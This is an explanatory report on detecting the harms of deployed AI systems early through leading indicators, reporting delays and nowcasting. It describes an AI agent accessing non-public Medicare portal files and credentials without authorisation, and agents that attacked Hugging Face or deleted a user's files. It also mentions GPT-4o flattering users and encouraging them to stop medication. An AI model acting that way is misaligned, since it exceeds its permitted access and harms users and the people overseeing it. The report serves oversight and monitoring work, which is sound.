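# Using Leading Indicators to Detect the Harms of Deployed AI Systems Sooner

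## Why accurate evidence of harm arrives late

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to answer medical questions, approve payments, read scans and drive cars, and some of those systems harm people. Testing before release catches some of the problems, but the rest appear only in use, so developers, hospitals, regulators and insurers monitor AI systems after deployment. Monitoring needs a record of what happened. The most trustworthy records, such as a biopsy result, a settled insurance claim, a court judgment or a follow-up visit two years later, take the longest to arrive. A *confirmed outcome* is a record of this kind, accurate but usually available only after a delay.

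Other signals come sooner but measure harm less well. A *leading indicator* is a signal that is available before the confirmed outcome and statistically related to it. The term comes from economics, where forecasters watch building permits because they tend to rise or fall before construction does. For AI systems, complaints, near misses and automated ratings of conversations can all be leading indicators, but they are only indirect evidence of harm. Many people who were hurt never complain, for example, and some complaints are about things that hurt no one. The practical problem is to use these quick, unreliable signals to justify concluding that harm has occurred, and to do so sooner than the accurate records alone would allow.

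### Outcome delay and the blind period

The *outcome delay* is the time between an AI system's action and confirmation of the action's outcome, and it varies widely between fields. A bank usually learns within days or weeks whether a card payment it approved was fraudulent, because it has to wait for the cardholder to notice and report the charge. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives that range for cards, and months to years for both clinical outcomes and insurance claims. It cites earlier studies for cards and clinics but none for insurance, so the insurance range is best read as a practitioner's estimate. Payment firms commonly observe a fraud model for 120 days or more before they judge it, presumably to include fraud that is reported late.

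The outcome delay has two parts. The first is the time between the action and the harm it causes. For example, a chatbot's false reassurance about a lump may not affect anyone's health for a year. The second is the *reporting delay*, the time between the harm and its entry in the data being monitored, since someone has to notice the harm and record it.

A deployed system keeps making decisions before the outcomes of earlier ones are known. Solozobov calls the interval between a decision and its confirmed outcome the *blind period*. For a system in continuous use, this creates a moving window that covers all recent decisions whose outcomes are still unknown. For example, if a fraud model handles 10,000 payments a day and each outcome takes 45 days to confirm, then at any time the bank cannot yet judge the latest 450,000 decisions. If the model broke last night, the first accurate evidence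 of the fault would arrive in 45 days. Until then, every chart of confirmed outcomes would show only how well the model worked before it broke.

Solozobov simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 card transactions and scored how well the remaining evidence could support a decision. At day 60, the score was 0.242 when the relation between a payment's features and fraud had changed, and 0.418 when nothing had changed. Solozobov devised the score, so the figures mean little in themselves, but the fall in the second case shows that evidence goes stale even when nothing has changed.

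### The stages of the time to detection

The *time to detection* runs from deployment to the date on which the evidence meets a stated standard for saying that harm has occurred or risen. The standard makes a large difference. One well-documented injury may be enough to say that harm occurred. To say that harm *rose* takes a comparison of rates, and therefore many cases. Either way the time divides into four stages:

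- Deployment to first harm: the system is in use and has not yet hurt anyone.
- Harm to recognition: the harm has happened, but nobody has realised it, or nobody has connected it with the AI system.
- Recognition to report: somebody knows, and the people who do the monitoring do not.
- Report to conclusion: reports accumulate, and investigators check them, until the evidence meets the standard.

If one case is enough to meet the standard, the time to detection is the total length of the four stages. If many cases are needed, the stages overlap, because some people report their injuries before others are injured.

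A leading indicator can help most by shortening the time between a harm and its recognition. For example, an automated check of a system's logs can detect a harm before the victim works out what happened. A leading indicator cannot shorten the time from deployment to the first harm. A near miss is evidence of danger rather than harm, though it may give valuable warning before anyone is injured.

How much time a leading indicator saves between recognizing a harm and reporting it depends on who sees the indicator first. If it goes directly to the people who must act on it, this delay almost disappears. If a company sees it first and takes a month to pass it on, an earlier signal makes that month start sooner but doesn't shorten it.

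Leading indicators can shorten the time from report to conclusion because they provide more events to count. When events occur independently, the random error in a count of *n* events is about √*n*, so the relative error is about 1/√*n*. A hundred events are enough to estimate a rate to within roughly 10 per cent (one standard error), and 25 events to within roughly 20 per cent. Suppose a hospital group confirms 4 injuries a month and logs 80 near misses a month. It needs 25 months to collect a hundred injuries, but about five weeks to collect a hundred near misses.

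The five weeks are enough to produce a precise figure for near misses, but not for injuries. Converting one to the other requires knowing how many near misses occur for each injury, and only confirmed outcomes can supply that ratio. A new indicator therefore saves no time until the accurate records have arrived once. After that, it saves time for as long as the ratio stays the same.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

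Most of these stages have fairly exact dates in one incident from 2026. In June, an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser) opened non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service without authorisation. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, runs this portal. OpenAI was running the agent internally on a research task about spending on medicines. The agent was not a product on sale, so "deployment" here means the moment OpenAI set it to work on the live internet.

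Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament. The stages are listed below in Australian Eastern time.

| Stage | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment to first harm | The agent reached the files in the course of one task, at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June (18 June in the United States) | Within one task |
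| Harm to recognition | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August | At most 54 days |
| Recognition to report | OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Report to conclusion | Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability existed | 5 days |

The press widely reported a gap of 84 days between access and notification, which Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June to 10 September. That count uses the American date for the access and the Australian date for the email; in a single time zone, the gap is 83 days. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI dated the discovery to mid-August, which roughly matches the internal record of 12 August. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026)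 confirms that the access took place in June and acknowledges that the company should have responded better.

Recognition probably took the most time, and it is the stage that a leading indicator could have shortened. OpenAI began looking only after a separate incident in July, when its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Its reviewers then searched records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the evidence had presumably been available since June. An automated check that flagged the run on the same day would have shortened the 88 days between access and confirmation by up to 54 days. Government systems also missed the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

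No indicator would have shortened the 29 days or more between recognition and report, because OpenAI already knew. Incentives and rules govern this stage, and no rule bound the company at the time. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* records that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged that notification was at their discretion. The email then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Word reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

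OpenAI stated in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company's later account, as summarised by A News, lists credentials among the things the model accessed. According to both accounts, there is no evidence that the model accessed patient records, and the portal holds only aggregate statistics. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor". The harm was modest and came from a single source, and the developer had records of the agent's run, yet the harm took almost three months to establish.

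### Seven years in the Netherlands

Harm takes far longer to detect when it is spread over thousands of households and no log records it. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a model to score childcare benefit applications for risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with high scores. Over the following years the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and in many cases it demanded that they repay whole years of benefit over minor paperwork errors.

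The Dutch National Ombudsman took up parents' complaints and condemned the treatment of 232 families in an August 2017 report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*. In July 2020, about seven years after the risk model was first used, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of applicants' nationality in the model had been unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that December, and the government resigned a month later.

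The model was only one of several causes. The 232 families had come under suspicion through an investigation of a single childminding agency, and the ruinous repayment demands resulted from how the authority and the courts interpreted the law. This mix of causes is partly why recognition took so long. A parent who received a demand could not see any score behind it or compare her treatment with that of other applicants.

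The records treated as accurate were also wrong for a while. Analysts would normally accept court judgments as confirmed outcomes, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments. An analyst who had checked the parents' complaints against the judgments of 2016 would have concluded that complaints were a poor indicator of wrongful treatment, even though they were better evidence of it than the judgments.

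### Counting use as well as harm

Even when reports arrive promptly, a rise in their number may mean only that more people are using the system. *Exposure* is the amount of use, or the number of people, that could have led to harm; it is the denominator of a harm rate. Consider an invented chatbot:

- January: 40 reported harms in 1 million conversations, or 40 per million.
- June: 80 reported harms in 3 million conversations, or about 27 per million.

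Reports doubled while use tripled, so the rate of reports per conversation fell by a third. People who have to treat or compensate the injured will care about the doubling, but those deciding whether the latest version of the chatbot is more dangerous than the previous one need the rate.

A harm rate calculated from raw counts tends to look as if it has just improved, because a company knows immediately how many conversations took place in June but learns of June's harms gradually. If only half of those harms are in the database when an analyst calculates the rate, the true count is 160 and the true rate is about 53 per million. The rate has then risen by a third, although the raw counts show it falling by a third.

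To calculate a rate for incidents like the Medicare break-in, the useful denominator is the number of runs that could have reached a government website. That number is smaller than the billions of runs that OpenAI reviewed, and harder to obtain. Dividing by all the reviewed runs would give a rate near zero, but it would include runs that had no live internet connection and so could not have reached such a site.

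### Late outcomes and scarce outcomes

An organisation may be short of confirmed outcomes for two different reasons. Outcomes are *scarce* when each one requires money or expert time, so the organisation can obtain them for only a few cases. They are *late* when they do not exist yet for recent cases.

An outcome is scarce if a larger budget would produce it today, and late if the only way to get it is to wait. Suppose a hospital uses software to read 10,000 chest scans a month. Whether the software overlooked anything visible on the scans is a scarce outcome, because radiologists can re-read 200 of last week's scans, chosen at random, and answer by Friday. Whether the patients whom the software cleared develop cancer over the next two years is a late outcome, because the hospital cannot learn it this year however much it spends.

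The difference determines which statistical methods will work, because many address only scarcity. *Prediction-powered inference*, a prominent example, uses predictions for all cases and corrects their average error with the few cases whose true outcome is known. Its basic form requires those few cases to be a random sample from the same population as the rest. The re-read scans meet that requirement, but two-year cancer outcomes do not, because every patient with a known outcome was scanned at least two years ago, perhaps with an earlier version of the software.

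The method will still return an estimate and a confidence interval, but both will rely on a correction that is two years old. Suppose the predictions used to understate the share of missed cancers by 1 percentage point and now understate it by 3. The corrected estimate will be 2 points too low. Having 20,000 old cases instead of 200 would narrow the confidence interval but leave this error unchanged.

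Sometimes an organisation can replace an outcome that arrives late with one that is scarce but available sooner, by measuring something different. The hospital does this when it asks radiologists what the software overlooked instead of waiting to see who falls ill. It gets evidence two years earlier, but the measure of harm is less exact because some of the overlooked findings would never have hurt the patient.

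## What can serve as a leading indicator

Radiologists' time is expensive, so they can re-read only a few hundred scans. Most leading indicators cost less to collect because people and computers produce them during ordinary use. For example, a pharmacist might reject a dose that the software proposed, a customer might complain about a refused loan, or a user might describe a bad experience on Reddit. These events are not confirmed harms, so anyone using them as evidence needs to know how closely they correlate with harm and which people's harms they miss.

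### Early signals in industrial safety

Refineries had this problem long before AI developers did. Major explosions are so rare that a refinery that counts only explosions learns almost nothing about whether it is becoming safer. API's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021), a standard from the American Petroleum Institute, sorts safety indicators into four tiers:

- Tier 1: unplanned releases of material with greater consequences.
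- Tier 2: unplanned releases with lesser consequences.
- Tier 3: challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve that has to open to prevent a rupture.
- Tier 4: operating discipline and management, such as whether staff finish inspections on time.

Tiers 1 and 2 have standard definitions and suit national public reporting. The American Petroleum Institute leaves each company to define its own indicators for Tiers 3 and 4, which are for internal use, so outsiders can't readily compare the earliest signals between companies. They won't readily be able to compare near misses between AI developers either, as long as each developer decides what to log as one.

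A standard list can also miss risks specific to one system. Safety researchers had long looked for general indicators, such as a maintenance backlog, that would work across a whole industry. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry* suggests that their lack of progress may mean no such indicators exist. Leveson (2014), in *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, proposed finding indicators for each system separately, starting from the assumptions behind its design. In slides on aviation, the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) reasons that accidents occur when an assumption was wrong from the start or has since become wrong. Analysts list the system's vulnerabilities, the existing controls and the assumptions those controls rest on. They then choose indicators that would reveal a failing assumption, and plan what to do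 if an assumption changes.

A hospital might approve scan-reading software on the assumption that radiologists will still look carefully at the scans it clears. The hospital can use the time they spend on each cleared scan as a leading indicator. If it falls from 60 seconds to 15, the assumption has probably failed, and the hospital can act before any patient falls ill. Viewing time does not measure how many cancers the radiologists miss.

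### Four tests of an indicator

Four properties determine how much a signal can contribute while the confirmed outcomes are still missing:

- Lead time: how long before the confirmed outcome the signal becomes available.
- Strength: how much the signal changes when harm changes.
- Coverage: what share of the people affected could appear in the signal at all.
- Stability: whether the relation between signal and harm stays the same as the product, its users and their habits change.

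An indicator's strength is easy to overestimate when harm is rare. Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases a month and harms 100 people. An automated check flags 90 per cent of the harmful cases and 2 per cent of the harmless ones, so it raises 2,088 flags a month, of which 90 are correct. If the number of people harmed doubles to 200, the total rises to 2,176, an increase of 88 flags, or 4 per cent. Chance alone would typically make two monthly totals of that size differ by about 65, so an analyst watching the total could not be confident that anything had changed.

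Poor coverage does the most damage when the people missing from the signal fare worse than the people in it. A stable signal must also be hard to game. If a company can lower the signal without reducing the harm, past data on how the two moved together can't reliably predict future harm.

### What each kind of signal records

A *near miss* is an event that would have caused harm if a safeguard, or luck, had not intervened. *Process Safety Metrics*, a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, lists challenges to protection layers and departures from normal operation as examples. An AI equivalent would be an access control blocking an agent's attempt to delete a customer database. Software can log the attempt within a second. But the log covers only dangers for which someone built a safeguard, so a harm that nobody foresaw may leave no near misses. A developer can also easily lower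 the count by narrowing the definition of a near miss. Even without such manipulation, a rise in the count could mean either that the agent is attempting more dangerous actions or that the safeguard is catching more of them.

*Complaints* contain the affected person's own account, which can describe a kind of harm that no engineer thought to measure. But they arrive only after that person notices something wrong, which may take hours or years. They also leave out people who don't know that an AI system was involved or that others fared better. The Dutch parents knew neither of these things. A company can reduce the number of complaints by hiding the complaint form, and an organised campaign can multiply it.

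Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose that an administrator collect the public's reports of problems with one specific system, combine them over time and act when they form a pattern. They knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. The best-known AI incident databases collect separate events involving any AI system, mostly from the news, so they are too coarse to reveal a fault in one product.

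An *override* occurs when a professional rejects the system's recommendation. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes recording overrides, and what the expert chose instead, as two of eight standard fields for every exchange between an expert and an AI system. This record is available within minutes. It omits errors in cases that no human reviewed and errors that the reviewer accepted, which are the ones most likely to reach a patient or customer. It also omits cases where an expert ignores bad advice without recording an override. The override rate will fall if staff stop checking recommendations, and an employer can push it down by making staff justify each override.

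*Automated ratings* come from a second model that scores the first one's output. In Tempest-Walters's scheme, a language model scores each output separately for agreement with the institution's policy and agreement with the evidence. In his example, an AI system recommends refusing a mortgage because the applicant has been in work only a short time. The refusal complies with the lender's policy, but it scores poorly on evidence because short employment is a weak predictor of default after accounting for income stability. In a small trial on published conversations, the two scores diverged for 51 per cent of outputs, so a single combined score would often have hidden the difference.

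Ratings can cover every logged conversation almost immediately, but they miss what happens after a conversation ends and how it affects people outside it, such as a patient whose doctor consulted a chatbot. In the trial, the rating model gave the same scores when it ran twice, but consistent scores can still be wrong. Tempest-Walters leaves the relation between scores and real outcomes to later research. He also lists known biases of rating models, including a preference for long answers. A developer could therefore improve its ratings by making answers longer without making them safer.

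*Public posts* can appear within hours and may come from people who would never file a complaint. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it encouraging people to stop taking medication and endorsing conspiracy theories, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Dai and colleagues, who recount the episode, point out that such posts mainly reveal problems that people enjoy sharing. Posts about slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients would probably never spread. Some users had also provoked the alarming answers on purpose, so their posts showed what the model could produce, not how often it did harm. Posting also takes little effort, so a competitor or an organised group can easily make a topic seem more common than it is.

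### Lead time against recognition

An indicator can arrive long before the confirmed outcome and still be too late to help, because somebody already knew. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, work this out for hospital models that predict deterioration in patients. The arithmetic applies to any early signal. Let t_A be the time of the alert, t_R the time when a clinician recognises the problem and t_E the time of the recorded event. Then:

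t_E − t_A = (t_R − t_A) + (t_E − t_R)

The left side is the lead time that developers usually report. Only the first term on the right measures time gained over the clinician. Suppose an alert sounds on 10 March and the hospital records the complication on 20 March, so the lead time appears to be 10 days. If a nurse wrote down her suspicion on 8 March, the alert was 2 days late, and it appears early only because the hospital took 12 days to confirm what she suspected.

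Yang and colleagues prove that a model can predict a disease perfectly and still add nothing to what the doctor already suspects. In their constructed case, a doctor suspects the disease in exactly those patients who will turn out to have it, and orders a test for each of them. The model's only informative input is whether the doctor ordered the test, and it raises an alert for every patient with an order one time step later. The alerts are always right and can precede the recorded disease by any length of time, yet each comes one step after the doctor's suspicion and adds no information to it. A routine check for data leaked from the future would find nothing wrong, because the order was already in the record when the model ran.

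If the hospital takes a month longer to record the disease, the apparent lead time grows by a month, even though the alerts come no sooner. People want leading indicators mainly because outcomes take a long time to be recorded, but that same delay makes a useless indicator appear to give early warning.

The difference shows up in data on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the condition above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Yang and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.62 for an early sepsis model from Epic, an American supplier of health-record software, on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment were excluded. An updated version did much better.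 Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across evaluations, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the evaluators counted only predictions made before the first relevant order for antibiotics or tests. Dropping the later predictions also changes the mix of patients, so neither fall measures exactly how much the model's performance depended on clinicians' actions.

No record captures the moment a clinician first becomes concerned, so evaluators have to use a proxy, such as a suspicion in the notes, a test order, the start of treatment or a diagnostic code. A code may be entered days after the first concern, so a developer who measures against codes will report a longer lead time than one who measures against test orders. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the proxy in advance and repeating the analysis with plausible alternatives.

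Whether a signal of AI harm counts as a leading indicator also depends on who has to be unaware of the harm when the signal appears. People complain, and experts override an AI system, only after they notice a problem themselves, but complaints and overrides can still come before anyone recognises the pattern. For example, a radiologist who corrects one missed tumour does not know that forty colleagues did the same that week. Near-miss logs and automated ratings sometimes come before anyone has noticed a problem.

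### Testing whether one group reports too often

Complaints are most useful when they reveal a pattern that no single complainant could see. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) presents a method for detecting one such pattern, in which a system harms some group of people more often than others. The method looks for groups that make up a larger share of the reports than of the system's users.

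Suppose a group accounts for 10 per cent of loan applicants and 20 per cent of reports. It is over-represented by a factor of 2, and Bayes' rule splits that factor into two parts:

over-representation = relative risk of harm × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average number. Relative reporting is unknown, so the analyst must assume a ceiling, *b*. If the test establishes over-representation of at least β, the group's relative risk is at least β/*b*. With *b* = 1.25 and β = 1.75, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

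The method requires knowing the make-up of the whole user population and setting a ceiling that holds, but it does not require every report to be true or every group to report equally. Analysts cannot confirm the ceiling from reports alone. The basic version also treats reports as independent draws from a fixed distribution, though Dai and colleagues say analysts can relax this assumption.

The database's administrator can repeat the test after every report. In the version that performed best overall, an imaginary gambler bets, for each group, that the group's share of reports exceeds β times its share of the population. The gambler's capital grows when a report comes from the group and shrinks when it doesn't. If the group is not over-represented, the capital has at most a 1 in *K* chance of ever reaching *K* times the starting stake. With 29 groups and a 10 per cent limit on the chance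 of any false flag, the administrator flags a group when the gambler's capital for that group reaches 290 times the starting stake. Dai and colleagues also tried a simple running count, with a strict threshold and with a looser one whose guarantee holds only approximately.

They first applied the tests to real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, taken in their original order from the US government's vaccine side-effect database. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, around when 12- to 15-year-olds first became eligible for vaccination. The looser count flagged the young men after 34 reports, on 22 February. Published studies identifying young men as the worst-affected group appeared later that year and in 2022, although officials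 may have known sooner.

These dates make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Dai and colleagues kept only reports that mentioned myocarditis. In early 2021, somebody would first have had to suspect that side effect, perhaps from the case studies doctors were publishing. The test also compares each group with its share of vaccinated people, not with its usual rate of myocarditis, so a group that develops the condition more often anyway would stand out even if the vaccine were harmless.

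The second experiment used American mortgage applications from 2019, for which the true disparities are known. The researchers took about 183,000 refused applicants at three large lenders and divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted applicants as harmed if they were refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No complaints existed, so they simulated three patterns of reporting. The table gives the betting test's averages over 100 random orderings.

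| Who reports most | Reports to first flag, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports to first flag, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Speed alone is a poor sign of a good indicator, because alarms came soonest when most reports came from people who had not suffered the harm. In the clearest case, which used the looser count with β = 1.6 and mostly weak applicants reporting, the first flag came after 271 reports on average, but the flagged groups had an average relative risk of only 1.05. Under that reporting pattern, some group reported 2.7 times as often per harm as the average. Over-representation of 1.6 then guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 1.6/2.7, or about 0.6,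 which is not evidence of extra harm.

Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 meant the betting test needed 11 to 26 times as many reports. Dai and colleagues advise starting with a low β and raising it, which their method allows without new data. When two groups suffer equally elevated harm, the test also tends to find the larger group first, so harm to small minorities takes longest to detect. Because the test compares shares, it cannot detect a fault that harms every group more than before. If an alarm takes only 61 reports, a few dozen coordinated false reports could also trigger it.

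### Sorting millions of public posts

Social media contains far more reports of harm than any complaints desk receives, but they are unsorted. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that sorts them with a language model. The team, mostly at Google, collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. The model selected 575,000 that described harms or worries connected with AI, and summarised each one. It then extracted short descriptions of the problems, merged duplicates and grouped the most common problems into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. Finally, it assigned every selected post to one or more of them.

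Two researchers checked the model's selection by reviewing 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. About 70 per cent of the accepted posts concerned AI harm, so roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts probably did not. Rowe and colleagues also report that the model found 97 per cent of the harm posts in this sample, which implies that one of the 50 rejected posts described harm. The 97 per cent figure does not apply to the whole collection, because rejected posts made up half the sample but about nine-tenths of the collection. If 2 per cent of the roughly 5 million rejected posts described harm, the model missed about 100,000 harm posts and found closer to 80 per cent of all harm posts. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on a single wrongly rejected post.

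Sorting by type of harm was more accurate. In a check of 60 posts with 129 labels, 89 per cent of the labels were correct, although the two human reviewers agreed on only 72 per cent of posts. User frustration was the most common category, at 45 per cent of posts, and much of it was routine annoyance with the product.

The sharpest surges followed changes to chatbots. About 8,500 posts expressed grief at losing an AI companion. They peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and temporarily withdrew GPT-4o, to which many users had become attached, and again in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good. Smaller peaks followed changes at Character.AI, a service for conversations with artificial characters, including its age restrictions in October 2025. As agents that could operate a user's computer came into wide use in early 2026, there was a steep rise in posts about agents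 that opened security holes or took unwanted actions, such as deleting one user's entire home directory while the user was away.

Rowe and colleagues conclude that the effects of product changes were visible "within days", where traditional methods take months. The posts did appear that quickly, but the pipeline found the surges in hindsight. The model derived its categories from all 18 months of posts, so in August 2025 there was not yet a category for counting posts about grief over a lost companion. The team also chose its 1,000 forums for their high share of AI-harm posts in May and June 2026, which probably exaggerates the growth towards the end of the period. Nobody has measured how often the pipeline would raise a false alarm if it ran live.

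The August surge also fails the test of lead time against recognition, because users complained so loudly that OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o without any help from the pipeline. A surge in reports of agents deleting files might be more useful, because each user knows about only one incident and may take it for bad luck. Those reports would still come from Reddit's users, who are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and the researchers did not test the model systematically in languages other than English. They also leave open whether users' worries predict later harm, so the posts have yet to pass the test of strength.

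## Correcting counts for reports still to come

A Reddit post enters the data as soon as it is published, but confirmed harms take weeks or months to reach a database, so the latest month's count of harms is almost always too low. For example, on 1 February 2022, Sweden's chart of daily COVID-19 deaths showed a decline. Two months later, after the late reports had come in, the figures for the same days showed that deaths had been rising. *Bayesian nowcasting with leading indicators applied to COVID-19 fatalities in Sweden* (Bergström, Günther and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to introduce the *nowcast*, an estimate of the current level of something whose data are still incomplete.

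A nowcast uses past reporting delays to estimate how many reports are still to come. If the database typically holds a fifth of a month's harms when the month ends, the analyst multiplies the latest count by five. Estimating that fraction and noticing when it has changed are harder.

### The reporting triangle

The analyst needs to know the day each harm happened and the day it entered the database. The invented table below groups a company's harms by both dates, as of the end of April. The figures are running totals, and in this example nobody reports a harm more than three months after it happens.

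| Month of harm | By the end of that month | One month later | Two months later | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9 | 24 | 40 | 50 |
| February | 11 | 26 | 40 | |
| March | 10 | 25 | | |
| April | 12 | | | |

The blank cells are for periods that haven't happened yet, and the filled ones form a *reporting triangle*. A manager who looks only at the latest total for each month sees 50, 40, 25 and 12, which makes harm appear to have fallen by three-quarters since January.

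To fill in the blanks, the analyst works out how much past counts grew from one column to the next. The counts for January to March grew from 30 to 75 in the month after the harm, a factor of 2.5. Those for January and February then grew from 50 to 80, a factor of 1.6, and January's finally grew from 40 to 50, a factor of 1.25. Multiplied together, the three factors make 5, so a count taken at the end of the month will eventually grow fivefold. The share of harms reported by then, *F*, is therefore 1/5, or 0.2. It rises to 0.5 after one more month and to 0.8 after two. The nowcast is:

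estimated total = harms recorded so far / *F*

This gives 40/0.8 = 50 for February, 25/0.5 = 50 for March and 12/0.2 = 60 for April. Harm held steady from February to March and may have risen in April, even though the raw counts fell from 40 to 12.

Actuaries call this calculation the *chain ladder*. Insurers use it to decide how much money to set aside for past accidents whose claims have not yet come in. Epidemiologists adopted related methods for HIV and AIDS, where reports can arrive years late, according to *Nowcast-It*, a toolbox for correcting for such delays.

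Calculating *F* from every report received so far makes it too high, because the recent months have contributed only their quick reports. The company's database holds 127 harms, of which 42 entered it in the month they happened. Those totals give an *F* of 0.33 and an estimate of only 36 harms for April. The chain ladder avoids the bias by comparing columns only for months old enough to appear in both. In *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections*, Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani (2021) corrected the same bias in American case records, and their estimates of the delays became more accurate for every recent day they checked.

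The triangle cannot correct for harms that nobody will ever report. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. Nobody could calculate the other 9 per cent from the reports alone. Aviation reporting is unusually thorough, so the missing share is probably much larger for AI harms.

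### How uncertain the latest month is

If 60 people were harmed in April and each had a 20 per cent chance of being in the database by now, the recorded number would have a standard deviation of about √(60 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 3.1. Dividing the recorded number by 0.2 to estimate the total raises the standard deviation to about 15.5, so April's estimate of 60 is too uncertain to establish a rise from March's 50. The true uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats *F* as known exactly when it is estimated from only three earlier months.

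Simple division is also unreliable when harms are few. If 5 people were harmed in April, there is a one-in-three chance that none of them is in the database yet. The nowcast would then be 0/0.2 = 0, and the formula would give a standard deviation of zero too.

Bayesian nowcasts cope better because they start from the assumption that harm today is probably close to its recent level. In the Swedish model, the expected number of deaths that occur on day *t* and enter the records *d* days later is:

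λ_t × p_(t,d)

Here λ_t is the expected number of deaths on day *t*, and p_(t,d) is the probability that a death on that day takes *d* days to be recorded. The model lets λ drift from day to day and lets the trend in delays change every two weeks. It also allows more random variation than independent events would produce. It outputs a range of plausible totals. A day without reports lowers the estimate somewhat but doesn't force it to zero.

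Some analysts prefer to discard the incomplete weeks and forecast the present from the complete ones. *An application of nowcasting methods* compares this approach with nowcasting from the partial counts, using norovirus cases in England in the winter of 2023/24. The nowcasts did better than the forecasts, although their performance depended on how consistently laboratories and hospitals reported.

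### Adding a leading indicator

Suppose the company also has a leading indicator, such as an automated rating of conversations, that has predicted past monthly totals with a standard deviation of 10. For April it gives 50. If its errors are independent of the errors in the count, the most accurate average weights each estimate by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation:

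(60/15.5² + 50/10²) / (1/15.5² + 1/10²) ≈ 53

The standard deviation of the combined estimate is 1/√(1/15.5² + 1/10²), or about 8.4. The indicator gets 71 per cent of the weight because it is more precise.

The indicator saves nearly a month. If the true total is 60, the estimate from the count alone reaches a standard deviation of 8.4 only when about 46 per cent of April's harms are in the database, which takes most of May. The indicator soon adds little to the April estimate, however. At the end of May it reduces the standard deviation from 7.7 to 6.1, and at the end of June only from 3.9 to 3.6.

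All of this depends on *F*. If *F* has fallen to 0.1 without anyone noticing, the 12 recorded harms imply a total of 120, twice the nowcast of 60. The stated standard deviation doesn't reveal the error, because the analyst calculated it from the old *F*. The indicator's estimate of 50 doesn't reveal it in this example either, because it seems to confirm the 60. If the analyst had known the new *F*, the estimate from the count would have been 120 with a standard deviation of about 33, roughly two standard deviations from the indicator's estimate. That difference would have been a reason to investigate both sources before averaging them.

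An indicator that tracked harm correctly would have given an estimate near 120, twice the nowcast of 60. Analysts should therefore compare the two estimates before combining them, since a large gap may be the earliest sign that reporting has slowed. Without this check, they have to wait until late May, when April's count may rise above the 30 that the old delays predict.

*F* is most likely to fall when harm is rising. Halliday, Stoner and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Bayesian Nowcasting of Severe Acute Respiratory Illness and COVID‐19 Positives*, note that staff absence and workload can greatly change reporting delays in Brazilian hospitals during an outbreak. A complaints team could easily have the same problem. If a faulty chatbot update triples the usual number of complaints, the backlog grows and the team enters a smaller share of them by the end of the month.

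The combination also fails if the indicator draws on the same reports as the count. Suppose a language model rates the severity of messages in the complaints inbox, and staff enter confirmed harms from the same inbox. A broken complaint form would then lower both estimates. If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the weighted average above has a true standard deviation of 10.1, which is no better than the indicator alone. The formula still gives 8.4, so the analyst would be too confident in the combined estimate.

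### What indicators added in epidemics

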